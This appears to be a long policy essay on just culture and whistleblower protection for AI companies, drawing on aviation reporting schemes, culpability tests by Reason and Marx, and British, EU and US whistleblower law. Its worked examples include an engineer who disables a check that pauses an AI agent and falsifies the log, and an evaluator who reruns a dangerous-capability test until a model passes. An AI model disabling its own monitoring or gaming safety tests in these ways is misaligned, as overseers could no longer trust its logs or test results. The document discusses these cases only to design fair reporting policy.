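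After a new Danish law gave air traffic controllers immunity for errors they reported, reports of aircraft losing their required separation rose roughly threefold, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Safety specialists often cite a much larger increase, from about 15 reports a year to 980, as proof that immunity works. The Global Aviation Information Network's guide to just culture, for example, gives both figures without a warning. Nørbjerg's account also gives both, but cautions that they "cannot be compared directly". The 15 were all losses of separation, while the 980 included many kinds of event that controllers had not been required to report before the law.

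A threefold increase is still large, and it concerns the mistakes for which Denmark had punished controllers. Pilots' reports also rose by more than 75%, according to the Danish conference paper, though some of that may have been recovery from the fall after 1997. But the law introduced immunity, secrecy and a fine for not reporting at the same time, and Naviair briefed every controller on the change, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the immunity contributed.

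The reports soon proved useful. In October 2001 a Scandinavian Airlines jet taking off from Milan hit a small plane that had entered the runway without permission. Naviair looked through its new reports and found 40 cases of aircraft or vehicles wrongly on Danish runways. It set up a task force, which found that signs and lighting at Danish airports were ambiguous and that some procedures needed changing.

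### The Dutch controllers and Europe's common rule

The usual evidence for what happens without immunity is a 1998 near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. A Delta Air Lines jet was taking off in poor visibility when its pilots saw another airliner being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers, and the court found them at fault but did not punish them. Moxon, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. "We are still suffering because of it," the head of the Dutch air traffic control service told him.

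This is probably the case behind the halving that Dekker mentioned in discussing prosecutions like the one in Kalmar. Moxon's report gives no counts or dates, and it attributes the figure to an agency that used the case to argue for a more open reporting culture. The head of the service also had reason to stress the harm, but he was in a position to know about it. The Danish fall after 1997 was of similar size, but was caused by publicity rather than a prosecution. Together, the two cases suggest that people stop reporting when they fear either punishment or exposure, and that a promise to protect them from only one may fail.

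Under Dutch law, people who reported aviation events had reason to fear prosecution. The psychologist Hudson points out in *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, that endangering aviation was an offence and that people usually report an event because it was dangerous. Almost any useful report could therefore be grounds for prosecution. Hudson recommended adopting the Danish approach, with a separate body to analyse the reports and a short list of acts that would lose protection.

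The European Union had by then set a minimum level of protection for people who file reports. Its 2003 aviation directive protected only mandatory reports, and Regulation 376/2014 extended the protection to voluntary ones. The regulation also protects other people named in a report and requires each aviation organisation to consult its staff and write internal rules on how it will apply a just culture.

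The European immunity is narrower than the American waiver in one respect. It covers breaches that the authorities know of "only because" someone reported them. If a European regulator had learned of the pilot's climb from radar, it could have penalized her despite her report, though it could not have used the report against her. But the European rule, unlike the American waiver, also binds employers.

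Legal protection has not made European pilots report everything. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 airline captains for a student thesis and found that the captains liked the idea of a just culture, but that it had not yet improved reporting as much as it could. Bjørn and Grønlykke recommend that airlines explain the concept better. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but Bond's proposal met the same difficulty in 1979, when the president of the main pilots' union told his members that the FAA would build cases from their reports, although the plan did not allow this.

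### The menu of promises

An AI company choosing what to offer its staff can pick from the same promises, but it controls only some of them.

| Promise | What it costs | Can an AI company make it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the report as evidence | The company may know of a fault and be unable to act on it against the person responsible | Yes, for its own disciplinary decisions, but not for courts or regulators |
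| No penalty from the state | Less deterrence, and some violators escape punishment | No |
| No discipline by the employer | The company gives up a sanction, and colleagues may think the outcome unfair | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Investigators have to work without telling managers whom to question | Partly, because courts and incident-reporting laws can require disclosure |

The promise not to use a report is the easiest to make, but at an AI company it may offer little protection by itself. The company could still dismiss the engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet overnight, because computer systems usually log such connections and it could rely on those records instead of her report. Radar likewise provided separate evidence of the pilot's violation, but the waiver protected her because it applied to the violation itself. The engineer needs an equivalent promise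 that covers her mistake however the company learns of it.

Only the state can promise not to fine or prosecute an AI engineer who reports her own mistake. That promise may matter less to her than to a pilot, since AI engineers have no government licence to lose, but it matters a great deal if the mistake harms outsiders or breaks a criminal law.

An AI company can promise not to discipline employees who report their own errors. Alaska Airlines told all its staff that it would generally not discipline employees who took part in an error investigation, even if they had broken standard procedures. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the exceptions included wilful disregard for safety, failure to report promptly (normally within 24 hours), and a "series of errors" showing a general lack of care. The airline defined a series as "anything over one" and left managers to judge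 each case. An employee who had already reported one mistake could not be sure it was safe to report another, which undermines a system that depends on repeated reports. An AI company would do better to copy the FAA's approach and state a fixed period and conditions.

Confidentiality is harder to deliver inside a company than it was for NASA. The people who receive reports may share managers with the people who decide on discipline, and the company cannot, as Denmark did, make it a crime to reveal a reporter's name. It can pay an outside organisation to receive reports and remove names before passing them on. Payment need not destroy trust. The FAA has always funded NASA's system, and an agreement protects reporters by stopping the FAA from obtaining their names. A company could sign a similar contract with the outside organisation. The contract would need exceptions for emergencies and for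 incidents that the law requires the company to report, and staff should know about these exceptions before they file.

A workable policy would promise an engineer that she will not be dismissed, demoted or lose pay or equity for an inadvertent error if she reports it within ten days of discovering it, even if the company finds the error first. The company could still retrain her or change her access while it fixes the fault, but it could not punish her if the mistake later proved expensive or embarrassing. It should put this promise in a contract she can enforce, because managers can rewrite an ordinary policy after an incident.

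## Drawing the line between protected error and punishable misconduct

If a company promises not to punish inadvertent errors, someone has to decide which errors were inadvertent. The American aviation programmes don't protect intentional disregard for safety, and Denmark's law doesn't protect gross negligence, but applying either term to a particular case requires judgement. Many organisations use tests adapted from the work of the psychologist James Reason and the engineer and lawyer David Marx.

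### Reason's questions

*Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) sets out questions to ask about any unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. An accident usually involves several such acts, and investigators should ask the questions separately for each.

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, it was probably sabotage or another crime, which is beyond what an employer can handle alone.
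2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? A medical reason for taking it reduces the blame.
3. Was the person knowingly breaking a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may have been reckless. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
4. Would a peer have done the same? If so, skip to question 6.
5. If a peer would have acted differently, did the person lack training or experience, or did the employer choose the wrong person for the job? If so, the fault is largely the system's. If not, the person may have been negligent.
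6. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training or a different job, but they are still not to blame for this error.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine someone else with similar qualifications and experience facing the same situation, knowing only what the person involved knew at the time. Reason also suggests asking real colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake. If they couldn't be sure, he considers blame inappropriate.

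The fifth question protects people who would be blamed under the substitution test alone. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to a rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London. A well-trained technician would have done the job differently, but this one was largely self-taught and had little supervision. Reason treats his error as mostly the system's fault.

James Reason treats only sabotage and the dangerous recreational use of drink or drugs as clearly unacceptable. Drug use for a medical reason, rule-breaking and possible negligence fall in or at the edge of a grey area that requires careful judgement. He considers the remaining unsafe acts blameless and estimates from experience that they make up perhaps 90% or more of the total.

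The substitution test excuses any bad practice that is common enough. The evaluator who reran a dangerous-capability test until the model passed could truthfully say that other teams did the same. Reason's order of questions helps because investigators ask about knowing violations first. A company can also choose the peers from outside the team.

### Marx's case for judging the risk a person took

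*Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001) compares three mistakes in handling blood for transfusion. In the first, a technologist goes to fetch blood that a patient had donated for their own use, stops to answer a colleague's question, and returns with blood from other donors. A second technologist notices the mistake in time.

In the second, a phlebotomist (someone who draws blood) knows she must label tubes at the bedside. The lights annoy the patient, so the phlebotomist turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, where she puts the patient's name on somebody else's blood. The patient later has a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion.

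In the third case, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor forges a colleague's initials rather than ask the supervisor for a required second check. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed.

Only the phlebotomist's mistake hurt anyone, but Marx expects most people to judge the forger's conduct as the worst. He concludes that discipline should depend on whether a person consciously took a serious and unjustifiable risk. The forger did, while the phlebotomist broke a rule on purpose but didn't see much danger in it.

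He contrasts this with discipline based on outcomes. A Texas hospital used to give nurses 5 points for a medication error if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed, so one fatal slip was enough. An intoxicated nurse whose error did no harm might score between 10 and 20.

Marx also sees problems with punishing every deliberate rule violation. One American airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and most of these violations had become normal practice. If an airline disciplined staff for all of them, he argues, employees would report that they had followed the procedure. The FAA's waiver has this problem because it covers only inadvertent violations.

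In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx sorts conduct into three categories. Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that increases danger, usually taken by someone who has persuaded themselves it is safe. Reckless behaviour is a choice to endanger others. Marx would coach people out of at-risk behaviour and punish recklessness whether or not it caused harm.

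### Dekker's objection

Dekker argues that these tests only appear to locate a line, because each question requires a further judgement, such as how to prove intent, who decides that a procedure was workable, or how far below the normal standard counts as negligent. In his view, people assign culpability afterwards and it is not a property of the act, so who draws the line matters more than where they draw it.

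Prosecutors in New Zealand charged a British heart surgeon with manslaughter after three patients died. The deaths could also be evidence of poor checks on surgeons who move between countries, a lack of regular skills tests like those pilots take, or failings at the hospital, which had given him medical students as assistants. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, but a criminal trial considers only whether the surgeon is guilty.

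Judges can also disagree about the same act. *Procedural justice for all*, an article on European civil aviation, cites the case of the engineer who had certified the Helios Airways aircraft that crashed in 2005. A Greek court convicted him of the manslaughter of 121 people, but an appeal court cleared him.

Marx accepts part of Dekker's argument. In the PSNet interview, he says everyone would call a surgeon reckless for operating without scrubbing, but doctors on ward rounds clean their hands only about half the times they should and nobody even coaches them. He says a hospital cannot make an act reckless just by calling it reckless. If it announces a strict rule and then ignores breaches, breaking the rule becomes at-risk behaviour again. How blameworthy an employee is therefore depends partly on whether the employer has enforced the rule. Marx's categories also grew from four in 2001 to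 five in 2019, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021).

Others defend drawing a line on practical grounds. Robert Wachter, a physician who interviewed Dekker for PSNet, replied that he had always understood just culture as a pragmatic attempt to fix systems while still treating some behaviour as unacceptable. Reason argues that dismissing repeatedly reckless people protects their colleagues, who may be in the most danger.

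Dekker accepts that people can and must distinguish protected error from punishable misconduct, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. He objects to guidance that only defines the line between them. A written definition is still useful because it restricts whoever decides. For example, a panel that must disregard the outcome can't dismiss someone because their mistake proved expensive. A company needs to specify both the test and who will apply it.

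Dekker recommends that a safety department outside the chain of management handle incidents, and that the peers of the person involved help decide what happens to that person. He also considers making prosecutors part of the aviation regulator, where they would understand the work better. The risk is that a regulator whose own oversight was poor would have a reason to blame an individual. A manager at an AI company who set an impossible deadline has the same conflict of interest, and should not judge the engineer who cut corners to meet it.

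The Flight Safety Foundation also warns that some organisations run every incident through a culpability flowchart, which treats front-line staff as guilty until proven innocent. A company can avoid this by using the flowchart only when there is some sign of more than ordinary error.

### How consistently people apply the tests

In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short animated videos of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including health workers, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. Participants received written definitions and classified each behaviour as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Their answers matched the researchers' only 48.4% of the time, while random guessing would have matched about a third of the time. Agreement was highest for reckless behaviour, at 67.4%.

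The researchers chose their answers by agreement among themselves after a pilot study, so participants who answered differently were not necessarily wrong. Participants also answered alone, and the study excluded anyone who had served on a patient safety or just culture committee. An experienced panel that discussed each case might agree more often. However, none of the videos ended in a death, and a death might make people harsher.

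In *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, Cromie describes asking staff at an aviation maintenance company how to discipline "George", a junior technician who damaged a part by using an unapproved tool, at a cost of $200,000. Further details made George look less culpable: the company stocked only one of the correct tools, another unit was using it, and senior colleagues often used the unapproved one. Cromie found that staff reasoned much as just culture recommends, but that the punishment they started from varied by site, region, role and experience. Managers tended to be more lenient than operational staff. The slides give no figures, but they suggest that the same act could earn a warning at one site and a harsher punishment at another.

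These results support Dekker's view that it matters who judges, especially for at-risk behaviour. They also suggest that people can recognise recklessness more reliably than anything milder, which is a reason to reserve punishment for it. An AI company could reduce the variation by using one panel for all its offices and publishing anonymised summaries of its decisions.

### When American law withdraws protection from a reporter

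The aviation whistleblower statute, section 42121 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, protects workers who report safety violations, but subsection (d) withdraws that protection from anyone who, "acting without direction" from their employer, deliberately causes a violation of aviation safety law. Section 5851(g) of the U.S. Code's *Energy Reorganization Act* makes the same exception for nuclear workers.

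These exclusions make it much easier for an employer to win. Normally, once a worker shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Under the nuclear exclusion, the employer only has to prove that the worker more likely than not committed a deliberate violation without being directed to, and the claim then fails even if the employer was retaliating. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2012) describes the case of Hibler, a worker who had falsely certified weld inspections. He lost, and the department's Administrative Review Board saw no need to decide whether his employer had retaliated.

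The exclusion can also apply to people with good motives. Three employees of Florida Power ran two unauthorised tests at a nuclear reactor to gather data on a safety problem they believed the company had neglected. The nuclear regulator acknowledged that they had exposed errors, but found that the tests violated the operating licence. According to the Administrative Review Board's *Final Decision and Order* (1998), the company dismissed two of them, and the third alleged that it had demoted him. The board accepted that they had not known they were breaking the law, but ruled against them because it read "deliberately" to include recklessness and thought they should have gone to senior managers or the regulator. Under a similar AI law, a researcher who ran a forbidden experiment to prove that a model was dangerous could lose protection.

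The words "without direction" help employees who broke the law under pressure from superiors. A jury convicted Siemaszko, who worked for a nuclear operator, of concealing facts from the regulator, but the board sent his whistleblower claim back for a hearing because his superiors had reviewed and edited the misleading documents. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, implied direction or pressure can be enough, but a supervisor's mere presence is not. The evaluator who reran the safety test would therefore need to show that his manager directed or pressured him to do it, not merely that the manager knew.

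One board member in Siemaszko's case proposed that deliberate misconduct should reduce a whistleblower's damages instead of defeating the claim. This seems the better rule, because a complete bar discourages reports from the people who know most. In a case under the Clean Air Act, which has a similar exclusion, a worker named Dotson had taken part in cheating on a required exam. He argued that the law should encourage wrongdoers who have a change of heart to come forward. The judge saw some merit in this, but ruled that the exclusion could apply only to such people.

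### Rewards for people who took part, and the Birkenfeld case

Laws that pay whistleblowers can still reward those who took part in the wrongdoing. The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it, and normally to keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. A court may reduce the share of someone who planned and initiated the fraud, but anyone convicted of a crime for their role in it receives nothing.

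Under Rule 21F-15 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reporting a violation does not bring amnesty for it. The SEC may still take action against whistleblowers over their own conduct, although it will take their cooperation into account. It also can't pay an award to anyone convicted of a related crime.

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker who had worked for UBS in Geneva, was both punished and rewarded. In 2007 he began telling US authorities how the bank helped wealthy Americans hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the criminal case against it. Birkenfeld had taken part in the scheme, and prosecutors complained that he had held back information about his dealings with his richest client. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, received a 40-month prison sentence and served about two and a half years. In September 2012, weeks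 after his release, the IRS awarded him $104 million.

Birkenfeld could receive an award despite his conviction because the tax whistleblower law denies one only to people convicted for planning and initiating the scheme. His conviction would have barred him from an award under the False Claims Act or from the SEC. His case shows that a government can punish a reporter's own crime and still reward the report. Nobody knows whether other bankers gave more weight to the prison sentence or to the award. Birkenfeld did not know his likely punishment in advance, and an AI employee deciding whether to confess would probably want to know theirs.

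### No exclusion in the AI bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, has no exclusion for deliberate violations. It applies the complaint procedures and burdens of proof in subsection (b) of the aviation statute, but doesn't mention subsection (d), which contains that statute's exclusion.

The bill prohibits retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information about the dangers and violations it covers. "Lawful" applies to how the person reports, not to anything they did beforehand. A reporter who had deliberately broken a safety rule would therefore still be protected, though someone who broke the law while reporting might not be. The company could still dismiss the reporter for the original misconduct if it had clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. This separates punishment for the misconduct from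 retaliation for the report, as the Siemaszko board member's proposal would.

### One engineer in three situations

Suppose a frontier developer uses an automatic check that pauses an AI agent whenever it tries to reach systems outside its task. An engineer disables the check for a night and later reports it. Nothing goes wrong, but she could have had any of several reasons for disabling it.

- **Slip.** She means to disable the check on a disused test machine and types the wrong machine's name. She reports it the next morning.
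- **Tolerated workaround.** The check often raises false alarms that stop long jobs. For months her team has disabled it overnight, against written policy, and the team leader knows. She reports the practice.
- **Deliberate and concealed.** The check works well and she understands its purpose. She disables it to meet a deadline and edits the log to show that it ran. Two weeks later, before anyone suspects, she confesses.

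The table assumes that the law requires the check and includes an exclusion like the nuclear one.

| | Slip | Tolerated workaround | Deliberate and concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's questions | Blameless if a peer could have made the same slip | System-induced violation if the check was unworkable, otherwise possibly reckless | Possibly reckless violation |
| Marx's approach | Human error | At-risk behaviour | Reckless behaviour |
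| Nuclear-style exclusion | Keeps protection | May lose protection unless the team leader directed or pressured her | Loses protection unless her employer directed or pressured her |
| What the report should earn | Full immunity from discipline | Immunity for past use of the workaround | Protection from retaliation and a lighter penalty |

In the case of the slip, the company should also make it harder to confuse the two machines.

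The tests differ most on the workaround. The engineer knowingly broke a rule, so a strict reading of the nuclear exclusion could leave her unprotected, even though Marx would only coach her. The company should give immunity to everyone on the team who describes what they did, because it needs to know how often the check was off. It should then fix the false alarms and announce a date from which it will enforce the rule. After that date, an engineer who disables the check can no longer cite the team's old habits as a defense. The panel should consider the team leader separately, since he could have had the check repaired.

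None of Reason's questions covers concealment. It still matters in the third case, because the edited log misled everyone who relied on it and is strong evidence that the engineer knew she was doing something wrong. As with the evaluator's falsified test, full immunity would go too far, but she should be better off than if the company had caught her. For example, the company might give her a final warning and remove her access to the monitoring system instead of dismissing her. She should get a lighter penalty only once, and only if she tells the whole story before anyone suspects.

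The company has to publish these terms in advance. The check appears in the log as having run, so an engineer who cannot predict what will happen to her if she confesses has a strong reason to keep quiet.

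## Guarding against false and self-serving reports

Managers who set up reporting systems often worry that some people will use them for selfish reasons. An employee who expects to be dismissed might report a danger so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. Others might accuse a rival, exaggerate a violation to win a reward, or confess to a small mistake before investigators find a larger one.

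A report made for selfish reasons can still be true. An analyst who finds that contractors can copy a model's weights may loathe the director who kept this from the board, but the weights are still exposed. Lawmakers have tried filtering reports by the reporter's motive, by what the reporter believed, and by whether the subject matters to the public.

### Britain's move away from motive

Britain's whistleblower law of 1998 originally protected most reports only if the worker made them in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), an employee had accused her manager of fraud and other misconduct. The employment tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed her allegations, but found that she had made them out of personal antagonism. The Court of Appeal agreed that she had therefore not acted in good faith, so the law did not protect her.

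The motive test gave employers a reason to investigate the reporter instead of the report. People whose manager has ignored or mistreated them are likely to feel some hostility by the time they report to someone above the manager, so such a test can exclude the people with the most to report.

Parliament changed the rule in 2013 so that a worker's bad faith no longer defeats the claim, but a tribunal may reduce the compensation by up to 25%. On an award of £80,000, a worker who reported in bad faith could lose up to £20,000.

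Parliament also added a condition that the worker must reasonably believe the report to be in the public interest. It wanted to exclude purely private grievances, because a tribunal had ruled in 2001 that a complaint about a breach of the worker's own employment contract could count as whistleblowing.

The Court of Appeal interpreted the new condition in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017). Nurmohamed, a director at an estate agency, believed the company was misstating its accounts to reduce the commission of about 100 managers, including himself. He was mainly worried about his own pay. The court held that he could have reasonably believed his report was in the public interest, even if that was not why he made it. Relevant factors include how many people the wrongdoing affects, how seriously it affects them, whether it was deliberate and who is responsible.

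### Belief tests in the EU and California

The European Union directive protects people who report, whatever their motive, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods, and must let those harmed by such reports claim compensation. The word "knowingly" matters because a penalty for being wrong would deter people who have good evidence but cannot be certain.

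California's SB 53 sets a lower standard for using its internal reporting channel than for being protected from retaliation. A large developer must give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel, which they may use if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or break the law's transparency rules. But they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out this gap. An employee could sincerely believe in a danger without reasonable grounds, use the channel as the law intends, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovers who they are and retaliates.

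The channel should arguably be easier to use than the legal claim. A company should want to hear a vague worry from someone who has seen a strange test result, even if a court would not find the worry reasonable. But employees will hesitate to share such worries if the company can punish them for it. A developer can protect these employees by promising in its own policy not to retaliate against anyone who uses the channel sincerely.

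The table shows how each law would treat an employee's report, assuming that it meets the law's other conditions.

| Law | True report made out of spite | Reasonable but mistaken report | Deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain before 2013 | Could lose all protection | Protected if made in good faith | Not protected |
| Britain since 2013 | Protected, but compensation may fall by up to 25% | Protected | Not protected |
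| EU directive | Protected | Protected | Not protected, and the reporter faces penalties |
| SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

The belief tests suit an AI company better. Investigators can check whether a reporter had access to a test result and whether that result supported the concern, but they can only guess at how much the reporter resented a manager.

### How often people lie

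Few organisations publish figures on deliberately false reports; they more often publish the share of reports that investigators substantiate. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines, put the median share at about 45% among its customers in 2023. The remaining reports include honest mistakes, true allegations that nobody could prove, and lies. Surveys of European companies by the University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons and the software company EQS suggest that at most about a tenth of reports are abusive. Companies classified the reports themselves, and some may have labelled a report abusive because they disliked it.

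Child protection research has more careful figures on how self-interest affects lying. *False allegations of abuse and neglect when parents separate* (Trocmé and Bala, 2005) used a Canadian survey of child maltreatment investigations. More than a third of the allegations were unsubstantiated, but caseworkers considered only 4% intentionally false. That figure was 12% when parents were in a dispute over custody or access.

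The comparison with custody disputes suggests that people with something to gain are more likely to lie, but that most of their reports are still honest. A company that dismissed every report from an employee facing discipline would miss many honest ones. However, a workplace differs from a custody dispute, and caseworkers can misjudge intent.

### A laboratory test of easy protection

*Whistleblower protection: Theory and experimental evidence* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) presents a game-theoretic model in which an employer can break the law, an employee can report it, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate. Some employees are unproductive, so the employer has an innocent reason to dismiss them. Whistleblower protection gives these employees a reason to report wrongdoing that never happened, because a report could save their jobs.

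The researchers then had people play the game in a laboratory under different rules. One rule protected employees based on what they believed, which made protection easy to obtain. A stricter rule made protection depend on the facts.

Belief-based protection produced more reports, both true and false. The false ones made investigations less likely to find wrongdoing, so the prosecutor had less incentive to investigate and the law deterred employers less. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

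The experiment supports the managers' worry, but it doesn't follow that AI laws should protect only reporters who turn out to be right. New York's law for private employees used to protect only those who reported an actual violation. In 1996 the state's highest court ruled against a nuclear laboratory worker who had reported a suspected overexposure to radiation, because a reasonable belief that a violation had occurred was not enough. New York has accepted reasonable belief since 2022. Reports about AI often concern a harm that has not happened and may never, so requiring an actual violation would leave many careful reporters unprotected.

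A laboratory game also can't show how large these effects would be at a real company, where an employee caught lying could lose their career. Its more useful lesson is that false reports do much of their damage by using up investigators' time, a problem a company can address without narrowing whistleblower protection.

### When investigators cannot open every report

Suppose an AI company receives 40 reports a year, 20 of them well-founded. Its investigators can open 40 cases a year, so they look into every report and find all 20 problems. The company then strengthens its whistleblower protections. Reports rise to 120 a year and well-founded ones to 40, but the investigators can still open only 40 cases.

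If they choose at random, a third of the cases they open will be well-founded, because 40 of the 120 reports are, and they will find about 13 problems. That is a third fewer than before, even though twice as many people reported a real problem.

Triage can reverse this. Suppose someone skims each report and marks it as a priority if it contains something an investigator can check, such as a dated test result or the name of a log file. This reader marks 32 of the 40 well-founded reports (80%) and 20 of the other 80 (25%). The investigators open 40 of these 52 priority cases at random and find about 25 problems.

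| | Reports | Well-founded | Cases opened | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new protection | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| After, choosing at random | 120 | 40 | 40 | 13 |
| After, with triage | 120 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| After, at random with more investigators | 120 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The triage does not have to be very accurate. To match the original 20 problems, half of the opened cases must be well-founded. There are twice as many unfounded reports as well-founded ones, so the reader only has to mark well-founded reports at twice the rate of unfounded ones. Marking 60% of the well-founded reports and 30% of the unfounded ones would be just enough.

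Triage also takes time, so the first reading has to be quick. If a full investigation takes 40 hours, the investigators have 1,600 hours a year. Spending two and a half hours on each of the 120 reports would use 300 of those hours, leaving time for about 32 investigations. At the accuracy in the table, the investigators would find about 20 problems, leaving the company no better off than it was originally.

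Once employees know what the reader looks for, a dishonest employee can put it in a false report, and an honest one who saw only part of a problem may be unable to provide it. The company should therefore investigate a few low-priority reports chosen at random. Reserving 4 of the 40 investigations for this would mean about two fewer findings a year, but over time the company would learn what kinds of problem the triage misses.

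The person triaging a report should also consider how bad the harm would be if the report were true. A sparse report that a model can escape its test environment may deserve attention before a detailed one about falsified expenses. The reporter's motive should not affect triage, though an investigator who opens the case may use it to decide which claims need independent evidence.

### Paying for reports

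Rewards seem to encourage false reports more directly than protection does. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and the False Claims Act offers similar shares.

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which found no sign that stronger financial incentives for whistleblowers led to more frivolous lawsuits. The paper covers fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, compared with only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

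These programmes discourage lies partly because they pay only after the government has recovered money, so an invented report is unlikely to earn anything. *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2021) concludes from a model that larger rewards need tougher penalties for false reports and courts accurate enough to tell true reports from false. It advises against rewards where courts often make mistakes.

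Financial rewards can also discourage honest reporters. Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 people for *The Incentives Matrix* and found that offering a reward sometimes made people less willing to report, perhaps because it made a moral act look mercenary. But in a laboratory experiment for *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found that rewards increased reporting and did little to weaken people's other motives.

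Rewards based on a share of penalties suit AI safety poorly. An employee who warns of a dangerous model before release may prevent a disaster, but there may be no fine to share. A percentage also gives an employee a reason to delay reporting while a violation grows. If a government wants to pay for reports about AI safety, a fixed award for information that leads to a significant correction would work better, provided that someone independent of the company decides which corrections are significant.

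### Who has to prove why the employer acted

Even when a report is true, the employer may have had an honest reason to dismiss the person who made it. Under California's general whistleblower law, each side must prove its case in turn.

1. The employee shows that they made a protected report and that the employer then dismissed or otherwise harmed them.
2. The employee shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. It can be one reason among several, and need not be the main one.
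3. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

SB 53 uses the same order of proof for reports of catastrophic risk, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also require employees to prove only that their report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that employees using this test under a financial whistleblower law do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

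The order of proof matters most to employees with mixed records. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, reported that his supervisor had told him to spoil the colour of slow-selling paint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. Lawson had also missed his sales targets, and PPG dismissed him. A federal judge rejected his whistleblower claim because he had not shown that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. In 2022 the California Supreme Court ruled that employees do not have to show this. An employee with a poor record can still win if the report contributed to the dismissal and the employer cannot prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

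### California's 90-day presumption

The second step is hard for employees because the evidence is in the employer's files and managers' heads. SB 497, a California law in force since January 2024, creates a presumption of retaliation, which the employer can rebut, if the employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same presumption to the federal AI bill. The European Union directive goes further and has no time limit. Once a reporter shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons.

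Employees who report AI dangers may not get California's presumption. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the state's Labor Code, which covers reports of lawbreaking by citing the chapter that contains the general whistleblower law. SB 53 put its protection for reports of catastrophic risk in a separate chapter, so a safety researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law may have to prove the second step without the presumption.

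An employee with poor performance could try to exploit the 90-day presumption of retaliation. Suppose an engineer receives a written warning on 10 January and has until 20 March to meet a list of targets. On 1 March, expecting to fail, he reports that the company has misdescribed a safety test. The company dismisses him on 25 March. Because that is within 90 days of his report, the law presumes retaliation.

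He still needs reasonable cause to believe his report, and the company can rebut the presumption with records from before 1 March. It can produce the warning, the targets and his results, and show that it dismissed other engineers who failed similar plans. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a case under federal discrimination law, the US Supreme Court held that an employer's "proceeding along lines previously contemplated" is not evidence of retaliation.

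Now suppose the engineer had good reviews until 1 March and received his first criticism a week later. The company has no earlier records to rely on and will find the presumption hard to overcome. The presumption is therefore only a small burden on an honest employer that documents problems when they arise. It may still make managers nervous about dismissing anyone who has recently reported, and a cynical employer can wait until day 91. The employee can still sue then, but has to prove that the report contributed to the dismissal.

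A company can protect itself and its reporters by keeping the reporter's identity from the managers who decide on dismissals. A manager who did not know about a report is unlikely to have retaliated for it. If the manager already knows, someone outside the team should check the reasons for a dismissal and the dates before the company dismisses anyone who reported in the previous 90 days.

### The OpenAI safety executive dismissed in January 2026

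OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal, and other outlets repeated both sides' accounts. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, the company told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

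The Journal's anonymous sources said that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which chief executive Sam Altman had announced the previous October. She had also started a mentoring group for women at the company. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised there. Landymore adds in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

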